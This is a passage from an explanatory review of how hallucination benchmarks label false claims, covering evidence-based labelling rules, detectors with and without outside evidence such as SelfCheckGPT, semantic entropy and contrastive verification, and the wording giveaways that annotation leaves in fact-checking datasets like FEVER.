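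A lack of supporting evidence can also count against a claim when the sources are incomplete, and AVeriTeC's guidelines let annotators treat it that way. They may mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted because so much has been written about her and none of it connects her to Canada. FEVER labels the same claim "not enough information", which also makes sense because its annotators judge from selected Wikipedia sentences, while AVeriTeC's annotators can search the web and see how much has been written.

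The AVeriTeC guidelines are cautious elsewhere, and an annotator who has any doubt should choose "not enough evidence". One claim was that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus. An annotator found no such announcement, but the official channels don't publish in English, so the search could easily have missed a real one. For a claim that India's central bank had banned a banknote, the annotator first established that the bank posts all its announcements on its website and then searched there, so the search covered a nearly complete list.

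The rule for quotations is similar. Before marking one as refuted for lack of evidence, annotators should look for paraphrases as well as the exact words. They should also show that other statements by the same person, ideally on the same subject, are easy to find. If they find nothing at all by the supposed speaker, the verdict is "not enough evidence". Oddly, this means a hallucinated quotation can be refuted if it is attributed to a real politician, but not if it is attributed to an invented professor.

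*PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist. It counts a concept as non-existent if it never appears in a large collection of web text. A later web search flagged 4.6% of the concepts as existing, but removing them didn't change the findings.

### Counting references that don't exist

This kind of reasoning works well for scientific references because the catalogues are so extensive. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They checked only whether a work with the cited title exists.

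First they searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, leaving 2.33% unmatched. Correcting badly extracted titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

Zhao and colleagues still didn't count every unmatched title as an invention, because some real works are missing from every database and some references had garbled titles long before chatbots. They took the unmatched rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess over it. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. Assuming the trends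 continued to the end of the year, they estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

Other causes could have raised the unmatched rate at the same time, but the excess was higher in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of language models. The estimate is probably low because it excludes invented references that have real titles, and it also excludes invented titles once several papers on Google Scholar cite them. People rarely caught the errors. Among such references in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% remained in the published version.

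This is good evidence that errors that nothing contradicts are common in practice. It also shows that absence is a limited source of labels, because Zhao and colleagues can estimate how many references are invented without knowing which ones, but a detector benchmark needs a label for each item.

### Requiring a source for every claim

If a model has to name its source, a fact-checker knows where the support should be, so its absence is meaningful. The citation in effect supplies the source guarantee that Glockner and colleagues found missing.

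*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this idea, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. A judging system then extracts individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, its details are wrong, or it doesn't support what the model wrote. For programming, the judge looks for non-existent packages and functions and gives one verdict per response.

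These are the percentages for two leading models of early 2026, without and with web search. Newer models have since replaced both, so the pattern is more useful than the levels:

| | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination rate across the four areas | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |
| Research questions: the reference fails | 28.1 → 6.4 | 38.6 → 7.0 |
| Research questions: the source doesn't support the content | 73.8 → 51.6 | 83.9 → 29.5 |

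Web search removed most of the bad references but a much smaller share of the unsupported content. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the models could not open PDFs, which contain most of the detail in research papers. A benchmark that checked only whether references exist would have missed most of the remaining failures.

The rates don't measure how often claims are false, because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, as does a claim that the cited source contradicts. Fan and colleagues don't separate these cases. Their example is a contradiction. A model wrote that a set of test questions covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the cited paper requires answers that don't change over time. The judge checks only claims with a reference, so a model that cited less would have fewer claims that could fail. On about 120 claims labelled by people, the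 judge agreed with the labels 97% of the time about references and 88% about content.

Another of their experiments complicates the idea that pure inventions are the typical hallucination. They asked models about made-up artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer questions about the made-up items, but were more likely to give false answers about the obscure ones. Benchmarks that count only refuted claims may still miss these errors, because so little is written about an obscure painting in a local gallery that a false statement about it may also go uncontradicted.

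### Errors that leave something to contradict

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by what the model's training data contained. In a Type A error, the data contained the correct fact. In a Type B error, it contained the false statement, or a true one that the model took out of context. In a Type C error, it contained neither, and the model made something up. An error can be both Type A and Type B, for example if the training data included both accurate news reports and conspiracy websites.

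Benchmarks built on refuting evidence work well for Type A errors. In one test, the researchers used C4, a collection of web text, as a stand-in for the training data of Llama models. When the models named the wrong college for a US senator, C4 usually contained a Wikipedia article that named the right one and so refuted the error.

With Type B errors, a search may find text that appears to support the false claim. Ravichander and colleagues looked at Python packages that models imported but that weren't in the official package index. Depending on the model, 38% to 72% of the names appeared in training data, though each sample had only 25 to 73 names. Some were names of private files in someone's project, and others were functions inside other packages.

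Others were real packages that the index lists under a different name. For example, `rest_framework` is on the list of hallucinated packages, but it is the correct import name for Django REST framework, which is in the index as `djangorestframework`. The index is complete for install names, but the models were using import names. The conference index has a similar gap because it covers only the main track.

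Type C errors are the hardest to refute, but a fact-checker can sometimes do it by inference. One of the benchmark's prompts asks about a supposedly famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Probably no text denies that they met, but Watt died in 1819 and Nietzsche was born in 1844. If a model invented a meeting between two people who lived in the same city at the same time, a fact-checker would have no comparable evidence against it.

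The three types describe training data rather than the evidence available to a fact-checker, and the researchers had to guess what most of the models had trained on. Still, a benchmark of refuted claims will probably contain too many Type A errors and too few of Type C. This skew matters less for summaries, because most of their errors distort the source, and a distortion is much more likely to contradict the source than an added fact is. Of 100 hallucinated statements from the better summarisers, 83 were distortions and 17 added an outside fact.

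### What each labelling rule misses

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule could matter. Suppose models make 1,000 claims, and 200 of them are false. Some text refutes 120 of the false claims, and nothing contradicts the other 80. A search can find support for 500 of the 800 true claims. No false claim has any support.

| Rule | Claims marked false | Of these, actually false | Precision | Coverage |
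|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only refuted claims | 120 | 120 | 100% | 60% |
| Mark every unsupported claim | 500 | 200 | 40% | 100% |

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the refutable false claims but only 40% of the others. It scores 95% on a benchmark of refuted claims, but it catches only 114 + 32 = 146 of the 200 false claims overall, or 73%.

Labelling every unsupported claim false would add the missing 80 false claims to the benchmark, but it would also add 300 true claims mislabelled as false. A perfect detector would flag only the 200 false claims, so it would appear to catch just 40% of the hallucinations.

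Both problems depend on the assumed numbers. If the detector did equally well on both kinds of false claim, the score of 95% would be accurate. It could even be too low, since Liu, Xue and colleagues found on one dataset that all six of their models did better on fabrications than on contradictions. If a search could find support for 780 of the 800 true claims, marking everything unsupported as false would have a precision of 91%. Scientific references are closer to this case, while claims about obscure people are probably closer to the original assumption.

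### Three verdicts and how to score them

One alternative is to keep the three verdicts separate. The same 1,000 claims then divide into 500 supported, 120 refuted and 380 with not enough information. No true claim is labelled "refuted", and the 80 false claims that the evidence doesn't contradict are not labelled "supported".

This makes the labels accurate, but it changes what the score measures. A detector that labels all 380 unsettled claims "not enough information" gets full marks on them without identifying any of the 80 false ones. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) also distinguishes whether the evidence is sufficient from whether the claim is true. If a chatbot showed users a warning for each unsettled claim, 300 of the 380 warnings would be about true claims.

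Three verdicts are also hard to reduce to one number. *LLMpedia* reports two main figures for the articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. If $n_s$, $n_r$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of supported, refuted and unsettled claims, they are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_r}\qquad\text{true rate}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_r+n_u}$$

For the random sample of articles, precision is 97.1% and the true rate is 68.4%. In the invented example, they would be 81% and 50%, while 80% of the claims are actually true. Precision is close to that 80% only by luck, because it would still be 81% if all 380 unsettled claims were false and only half the claims were true.

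Leaving out unsettled claims also creates a bad incentive. A model is penalised for getting the opening year of a famous bridge wrong, but not for inventing a bookshop and praising its collections. The true rate has the opposite fault, because it penalises correct facts about obscure subjects.

Another weakness of plain accuracy is that it treats all wrong verdicts alike. Marking a refuted claim "supported" presents a falsehood as true, which is worse than marking it "not enough information" and failing to warn the user that it is false. A benchmark can penalize the first mistake more heavily, but someone has to decide how much more, and that decision may change how the detectors rank.

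Finally, the line between "refuted" and "not enough information" is a matter of policy, and annotators often disagree about it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* examines some cases in which the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The dataset labeled these claims "refuted", but the model acting as judge answered "not enough information" because the passages contained nothing about the event itself. Both answers are reasonable. In the sample from PolitiFact and Snopes, fact-checkers had refuted 14 of the 75 false claims by showing that the source was unreliable, so a benchmark that adopted the judge's standard would move nearly a fifth of the false claims out of the "refuted" class.

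## The case for detecting errors without outside evidence

If a model gives three different dates for one person's birthday, as in the test by Kalai and colleagues, at least two must be wrong. A reader can tell this without knowing the birthday or looking it up. Some detectors rely on signs like this from the model itself.

The best argument for detectors that use no outside evidence is that chatbot users often have no trusted text to check answers against. A model that makes up the collections of a non-existent bookshop will probably make up different ones if asked again, and a detector can still notice the difference within seconds.

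### Asking the question again

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares a model's answer with its other answers to the same question. Suppose a model says that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933. The detector has the model answer several more times, with some randomness in its choice of words. In one version, an NLI model then estimates how likely each of the $N$ new answers is to contradict each of the $M$ sentences in the original, and the score is the average:

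$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}P(\text{answer } j \text{ contradicts sentence } i)$$

If four of five new answers give 1937, and the NLI model assigns a contradiction probability of 0.9 to each of those four and 0 to the fifth, the score is 0.72.

An evidence-based detector can make the same comparison, but it compares the original answer with evidence instead of with the model's other answers. When both answers come from the model, a contradiction shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. The score would also be 0.72 if the original answer had been 1937 and four of the new ones 1933.

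*Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and three co-authors published in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. It sorts the sampled answers into groups that mean the same thing. If $p(c)$ is the share of the probability that belongs to group $c$, then

$$\text{semantic entropy}=-\sum_{c}p(c)\ln p(c)$$

For example, the five answers might be "1937", "In 1937", "It opened in 1937", "1933" and "In 1933". If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be $\ln 5$, or 1.61, the highest value for five answers. Sorted by meaning, they form two groups with shares of 3/5 and 2/5, and the entropy is 0.67. If all five meant 1937, it would be zero. This example estimates the shares by counting, but a detector with access to each answer's probability can use that instead. Grouping is useful because a model can phrase a well-learned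 date in many ways, and those differences aren't signs of error.

### Token probabilities and hidden states

Sampling several answers takes time, and some detectors need only one. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each token, and *perplexity* combines these for a whole answer of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n\right)^{-1/n}$$

An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 has a perplexity of 1.8. High perplexity suggests an error, though a true answer can also score high if its phrasing is unusual. Another method is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability of the reply "False" as the score. The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence.

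Other detectors use the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at each layer. SAPLMA, for instance, is a classifier trained on the hidden states for statements labelled true or false. It might pick up signs of error that don't appear in the text. But training it requires labelled examples, and running it requires access to the hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model don't usually provide.

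*When the Wrong Key Wins* proposes a more unusual method, which removes words from the question and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. In one example, the model had to name a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was *not* associated with an act called the All-Stars. It chose Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, although the second clue rules Clapton out. According to the paper, the model associates the record label more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart. If so, removing the label from the question should shift its preference to Stewart. When the original answer is right, removing the most important clue should leave the model with no clear preference. A classifier then learns to tell these two patterns apart.

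### Errors that a model repeats

Comparing answers works only if the errors vary. If a model gives 1933 every time, SelfCheckGPT finds no contradictions and semantic entropy is zero, just as if it had given 1937 every time. Perplexity may not help either, since a model that always writes "1933" likely assigns it a high probability. Semantic entropy is explicitly aimed at errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

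Outside evidence doesn't have this weakness, because a page that gives the opening date refutes the claim however often the model makes it.

### Comparing an answer with evidence

MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) is a model that scores how well a text supports a claim. It should give the claim about 1933 a low score whether the page dates the opening to 1937 or never mentions it, because MiniCheck doesn't distinguish between a text that contradicts a claim and one that doesn't address it.

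*Contrastive verification* also scores a rival answer. If $s(E,y)$ is the support that evidence $E$ gives to answer $y$, the risk that the model's answer is wrong is

$$s(E,y_{\text{rival}})-s(E,y_{\text{model}})$$

If the page supports "1937" much better than the model's answer, "1933", the difference in support is large and the detector flags the model's answer. Support that both answers share cancels out. The drawback is that the detector needs a rival answer, which multiple-choice questions supply but most questions people ask a chatbot don't.

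### Searching for counter-evidence

MiniCheck and contrastive verification both need someone to supply the evidence. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) describes a system that searches for evidence against its own answer. It is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search. Ravishankara is concerned that searches tend to return pages that share the question's assumptions. For example, a search for the health benefits of eating glass may return satire and old myths.

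The system works in four steps:

1. It searches with the user's question and drafts an answer from the results.
2. It writes new queries designed to find evidence against the draft, and searches again.
3. An NLI model estimates the probability that each new passage contradicts the draft.
4. If the highest of these probabilities is at least 0.5, the system rejects the draft and writes a new answer using both sets of passages. Otherwise it keeps the draft.

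In one case, the draft recommended a defibrillator for a patient whose heart had flatlined, a treatment often shown on television. The second search found medical guidelines that call for CPR instead, and the system corrected its answer.

Ravishankara tested the system with GPT-4o on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The comparison was with two earlier designs, Self-RAG and CRAG, which check whether the retrieved passages are relevant and adequate but don't look for counter-evidence. All three used the same stored search results and could make at most two searches per question, with three passages from each. There were two collections of stored results, the second of which contained more counter-evidence:

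| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG, correct answers | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| CRAG, correct answers | 71.4% | 73.9% |
| FVA-RAG, correct answers | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| FVA-RAG, drafts rejected | 24.5% | 29.3% |

The gains over both alternatives are statistically significant, but the system also introduces some errors. With the second collection, it was right on 124 questions that Self-RAG got wrong and wrong on 60 that Self-RAG got right. The extra counter-evidence led it to reject 39 more drafts, yet it answered only two more questions correctly.

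Ravishankara doesn't report how many of the rejected drafts were wrong, so these results show that the whole system answers better than two others, but not how well it detects errors. Two of the three published examples of "falsified" drafts look more like unsupported claims than refuted ones. One draft said that LSD can stay in the spinal fluid for years, and the system rejected it because there was no scientific evidence for the claim. The system also rejected the true statement that people swallowed by a wolf can be rescued "in some legends". TruthfulQA is a favourable test for this design because people have written many articles debunking the misconceptions it covers.

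### Scientist QA

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a dataset that shows how much evidence can help. They collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names and picked the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. The resulting dataset, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

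Four model families from early 2026, all since replaced by newer models, were tested in two settings each and had error rates from 2.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 37.2% (DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning). Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately, for example whether Einstein had won the Nobel Prize and whether Witten had. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking got 23.9% of the main questions wrong, and in 61% of those cases it answered both separate questions correctly. So the model often had the relevant facts but failed to use them. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the better-known one, so the errors don't simply reflect a preference for famous names.

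Asking a model how confident it was didn't reliably expose these errors. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning reported an average confidence of 84.9 out of 100 both when it was right and when it was wrong. Claude with more thinking did show a difference, averaging 88 when it was right and 74 when it was wrong. Asking a different model wouldn't always have helped either, since all eight configurations failed on the same ten questions.

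In July 2026, Hu and colleagues reported how well several detectors found the errors of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. In September, *When the Wrong Key Wins*, by an overlapping team, added the method that removes keywords, along with results for TriviaQA, GSM8K (maths word problems) and DROP (questions about a passage). These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | Scientist QA | Scientist QA, facts known | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
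|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| SAPLMA | 0.657 | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 |
| Keyword removal | 0.794 | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| MiniCheck | 0.809 | 0.717 | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.604 |
| Contrastive verification | 0.987 | 0.926 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |

On the full set, SelfCheckGPT does little better than chance and contrastive verification is almost perfect. But both papers warn that the comparison is unequal. For Scientist QA, MiniCheck and contrastive verification received complete profiles of the scientists after the model had answered, while the other detectors received none.

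The profiles make the questions very easy. When Hu and colleagues put both profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. Each question also has only two answers, one of them correct. Contrastive verification therefore amounts to answering the question again with access to the profiles and checking whether the result matches the original answer. The gap between 0.580 and 0.987 mostly shows how useful the profiles are.

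The other datasets lack such profiles, and contrastive verification scored close to chance on two of them. For GSM8K and DROP, a language model also had to write the rival answers, so a rival could be as wrong as the answer it was compared with.

Repeated errors explain part of SelfCheckGPT's low score on Scientist QA. The researchers took 453 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly despite having the facts, and had the model answer each one six more times. On at least 258 of them (57%), the model was wrong in five or six of the new attempts.

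Lucky guesses may be another reason. The researchers attribute 43% of the errors on the full set to missing knowledge, which should make a model's answers vary and so help SelfCheckGPT detect the errors. But a model that guesses between two scientists is right half the time, and its correct guesses will look as unstable as its wrong ones.

The keyword method had the highest score of any detector without evidence on Scientist QA, but it was helped by training its classifier on labelled answers to the same kind of question and by comparing the model's answer with the other candidate. Without the other candidate, its AUROC on the questions with known facts fell from 0.902 to 0.866 (on a slightly different sample from the one in the table). Removing keywords also accounted for only part of its score. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier that used only hidden states from the original question reached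 0.894, and adding the hidden-state changes caused by removing keywords raised this to 0.910. The gain was larger for other models and on new subjects. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same addition raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.853.

Detectors that learn from examples can also lose accuracy when the test questions differ from the training questions. The keyword method scored 0.919 on DROP after training on DROP, but 0.709 after training on TriviaQA. SAPLMA scored 0.612 when it was trained on questions about scientists and tested on answers about athletes, musicians and buildings. Another classifier of hidden states had an AUROC of 0.808 on Scientist QA when the same scientists could appear in both the training and test questions, and 0.626 when they could not.

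### Ranking the families across many tasks

Scientist QA is designed to be difficult for detectors that don't use outside evidence, so it is a poor guide to how they perform in general. OpenHalDet, by Li and colleagues, tests them more broadly, as it also covers summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. None of its detectors uses outside evidence, so it can't show how they compare with MiniCheck or FVA-RAG.

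Li and colleagues sort the detectors by the access they need. Here are the average AUROCs over all 17 datasets for answers from four models:

| What the detector reads | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.661 | 0.676 | 0.606 | 0.618 |
| Token probabilities | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.646 | 0.652 |
| Hidden states | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.650 | 0.658 |

The detector families perform surprisingly similarly. On average, detectors that use hidden states do almost no better than those that use token probabilities, and for the smallest model they do slightly worse than those that read only the text. An AUROC of about 0.65 means a detector ranks roughly two out of three pairs correctly, which is too weak for most practical purposes.

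The differences within each family are much larger. For Llama-3.2-3B, the hidden-state detectors ranged from 0.567 for one called CCS to 0.755 for one called MIND. These are the scores of some individual detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to two kinds of task:

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.666 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.644 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI version) | 0.737 | 0.644 |
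| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.559 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.521 |

Perplexity, which needs only one answer, outperforms semantic entropy, which needs several. Li and colleagues sampled only five extra answers per question, and semantic entropy might do better with more, but sampling takes the most compute. In their measurements, methods that generate repeated answers consistently used more compute than those that reuse the probabilities or hidden states from a single answer. The extra compute was easier to justify for reasoning and code than for ordinary questions.

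No detector in the second table does well on summaries, even though the source article is in the prompt. A measure that averages over a whole summary may hide a single invented detail.

SAPLMA's lead also comes from extra information, in this case labelled examples. Li and colleagues set aside 60% of each dataset for training, so SAPLMA was trained on right and wrong answers to the same kind of question it was tested on, while perplexity needs no training. A company deploying a chatbot may have few labelled errors to train on, and the Scientist QA results suggest that labels from one subject are of limited help with another.

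Combining detectors that use different signs can improve detection. On GSM8K, *When the Wrong Key Wins* combined SelfCheckGPT with the keyword method and raised the AUROC from 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT alone to 0.821. A similar combination brought no improvement on Scientist QA.

### What refuting evidence can test in each family

A benchmark built on refuting evidence can include that evidence in the input to MiniCheck or a contrastive verifier. The score then measures how well the detector compares a claim with a text. For a system like FVA-RAG, the benchmark can withhold the evidence and test whether the system finds it.

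SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, perplexity and SAPLMA do not take evidence as input. A benchmark that tests them can use evidence only to label which of the model's answers were wrong, and then compare the detectors' scores with those labels. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini used reference answers in the same way, to label each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention.

Labels alone aren't enough to test these detectors, because most of them also need the model that made the error. When an annotator creates an error by changing 1937 to 1933 in a claim about a bridge, as in FEVER, SelfCheckGPT has no original model to sample from again. A researcher could turn the claim into a question and ask a model, but that would test what the model says about the bridge, not whether the detector can catch an error the model made. Perplexity and hidden states can be computed for any sentence, and the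 first tests of SAPLMA used ready-made true and false statements about subjects like cities and animals. But a model may process a sentence it is given differently from one it generates.

Datasets of model answers, such as the Japanese one by Niwa and colleagues, are more suitable. But outsiders can't read the hidden states of commercial models like GPT-4, and can sample new answers only while the companies still offer those models.

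The main argument for detectors that use no outside evidence is that they could catch errors that no text contradicts. A benchmark that takes its false claims only from refuting evidence can't test this.

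## Whether detectors weigh the evidence or recognise how the test was made

An annotator who turns a true sentence into a false claim can leave traces of the change. "The Golden Gate Bridge has never opened" is an odd thing to write, and a detector could label it false without using any evidence. If many of a benchmark's false claims are like this, a detector can score highly by recognising the traces the annotators left.

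### Guessing the verdict from the claim alone

The usual test for wording that gives away the verdict is a claim-only baseline, a classifier given the claims without the evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER's claims alone. It got 61.7% of the verdicts right, while giving the same answer every time would get 33.3%. A leading system that also used the evidence scored only 8 percentage points higher than BERT.

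Much of this comes from negation. To find the giveaways, the researchers ranked each two-word phrase $w$ by how strongly it goes with a label $l$:

$$\text{LMI}(w,l)=p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The fraction is large if the label is much more common among claims with the phrase than among claims in general, and the factor $p(w,l)$ keeps rare phrases from reaching the top. The top phrase for the label "refuted" was "did not", and 83% of its occurrences in the training data were in refuted claims, although refuted claims make up less than a quarter of FEVER. The figure was 90% for "yet to" and 88% for "failed to". The interface's warning against "not" may have led some annotators to use phrases like "failed to".

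A claim-only classifier could also succeed by knowing facts about the world. To test this, Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Its accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so background knowledge doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

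A detector that ignores the evidence will still be useful in practice if it has learned that the bridge opened in 1937, but not if it has learned to flag claims containing "failed to".

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, RoBERTa. On supported and refuted claims only, RoBERTa scored 79.1% from the claim alone and 92.2% with the evidence. The paper also found giveaways in claims people had made in real life. On two datasets of such claims, RoBERTa did better without the accompanying text, which isn't really evidence in those datasets. So collecting natural claims doesn't remove the problem, although according to the paper it is worse in FEVER.

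### Swapping the evidence

Schuster, Shah and colleagues also built a test in which the wording of the claim can't help. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER, then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence stating a contrary fact. Combining them gives four pairs:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
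| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim appears once with each verdict, so a detector that ignores the evidence gets exactly half of the claim-evidence pairs right. The researchers expanded 239 pairs from FEVER into 956 this way. Two people relabelled 285 of the 956 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

Three systems trained on FEVER scored between 81% and 86% on its supported and refuted claims, but only between 56% and 59% on the new pairs, where guessing would score about 50%. Giving more weight to training examples that break the usual patterns, such as true claims containing "did not", raised two systems' scores on the new pairs by about 3 points but lowered their scores on FEVER.

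Part of the drop may instead occur because the new evidence is fictional. Tim Roth really is English, and a model that has learned this may rely on it rather than the text. That is a failure in a test of whether a detector uses its evidence, but it's not so clearly a fault in a detector that has to find false claims in a chatbot's answers.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Their dataset, VitaminC, takes most of its text from edits to Wikipedia, which were not written for a test. One edit, for example, changed the sales figure for the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that Prius sold fewer than 5 million units, and the new one refutes it.

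Annotators examined about 305,000 edited sentences and found that 35% of the edits changed a fact. For each of these edits, they wrote two claims where possible, one supported only by the old version and one supported only by the new version. They avoided copying exact figures because a detector could have used the number of shared words as a clue. This produced 325,724 pairs of claims and evidence. Annotators created another 163,180 pairs by editing the evidence for FEVER claims.

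One test of whether models react to the evidence used FEVER claims, with the evidence edited so that the verdict should change. A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases. After training on VitaminC as well, it did so in 86%.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay also tested a larger model trained only on FEVER. It scored 96.5% on FEVER, 84.2% on edits that annotators had invented and 58.6% on real Wikipedia edits. The last two figures aren't directly comparable, because only the real edits include claims with the verdict "not enough information", which make up 21% of that test set. Even if the model got all of those wrong, it scored at most 74% on the rest, at least 10 points below its score on the invented edits. Real edits also change different kinds of fact, often numbers, which may explain some of the gap. With VitaminC added to its training data, the model scored 88.9% on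 the real edits and lost only 0.4 points on FEVER.

### Looking for giveaways during annotation

Another remedy is to look for giveaways while people are still writing the claims. For *FEVEROUS*, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) collected 87,026 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia text and tables. Throughout, the researchers measured how strongly individual words went with each verdict and found no strong association. Their claim-only baseline had an accuracy of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for always answering "supported". For FEVER, the corresponding gap was 28 points.

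It is hard to tell which change made the difference. The claims average 25 words, against 9 in FEVER, so a single odd phrase may be a weaker clue to whether the claim is true. Annotators wrote claims in sets of three and were told whether to make the first true or false, because people tend to write true claims when given the choice. About 30% of the instructions for altering a claim were still to negate it. Aly and colleagues found that altered claims were more often refuted, but they didn't publish which claims had been altered.

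A claim-only baseline also can't reveal giveaways in the evidence, because it is given only the claims. In FEVEROUS, evidence from the very top of a page was slightly more likely to go with the verdict "supported". A detector that is given the location of the evidence could use this pattern.

### How language models respond to "not"

Systems from 2019 learned the task mostly from FEVER itself. Language models also have tendencies learned from other data, and some of these, too, involve negation.

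In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) took statements from three hallucination benchmarks and had GPT-4o insert "not" once in each, making true statements false and false ones true. For instance, the false claim that the bridge opened in 1933 would become the true claim that it did not open in 1933. After automatic checks and their own review, they kept 1,950 of 6,257 examples and called the dataset NegHalu.

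Four small models then judged the statements before and after negation. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 76.5% to 55.3%. The problem is clearest in Mistral-7B's results on the part of the dataset that comes from HaluEval, a popular collection of hallucinated answers. It recognised 427 of 600 true statements before negation and only 39 of 600 afterwards, while the number of false statements it caught rose from 413 to 578. It was calling nearly every statement with a "not" a hallucination. Doing this would raise a model's score on FEVER, but it gives an accuracy of about 50% on a test with equal numbers of true and false negated statements.

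Some of these verdicts are more reasonable than they look. If someone asks which industry two people work in, "Richard Hawley is not a chef" may be true, but it doesn't answer the question. Seo and colleagues removed or rewrote nonsensical or false examples, but a true negation can still be a poor answer. The models are also small (4 to 8 billion parameters), so the results are weak evidence about current leading models.

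### Finding the altered phrase

A correct verdict doesn't show that a detector has found the error. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,001 answers from a science forum on Reddit. A language model altered each answer by negating a sentence or replacing a term, such as "DNA" with "RNA". Human annotators kept only alterations that were plausible, false and correctly marked.

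Nine models, given no evidence, then had to judge whether an answer contained an error and, in a separate task, locate the error in an altered answer. GPT-4o made the right judgment 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When told that an answer contained a wrong term, it identified the term 47% of the time. It found 66% of the negations, but for these it had to identify only the sentence, which is easier than identifying a single term.

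The researchers sorted 5,826 wrong guesses made by seven open models and found that 61% had no connection in meaning with the altered phrase. They describe these as "salient distractors", words that stand out in a scientific text. Their breakdown only partly supports this description, since technical terms and named entities account for about 21% of the wrong guesses and general phrases for 35%. About nine in ten wrong guesses shared no characters with the altered phrase, so the models were usually choosing the wrong part of the text.

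All nine models are now well out of date, so the scores matter less than the method. If a benchmark scores only the verdict, a model gets full marks even when it flags an answer for the wrong reason. Wang, Preiß and colleagues had altered the answers themselves, so they knew which words were wrong and could check whether a model's reason was right.

### Answers in the prompt

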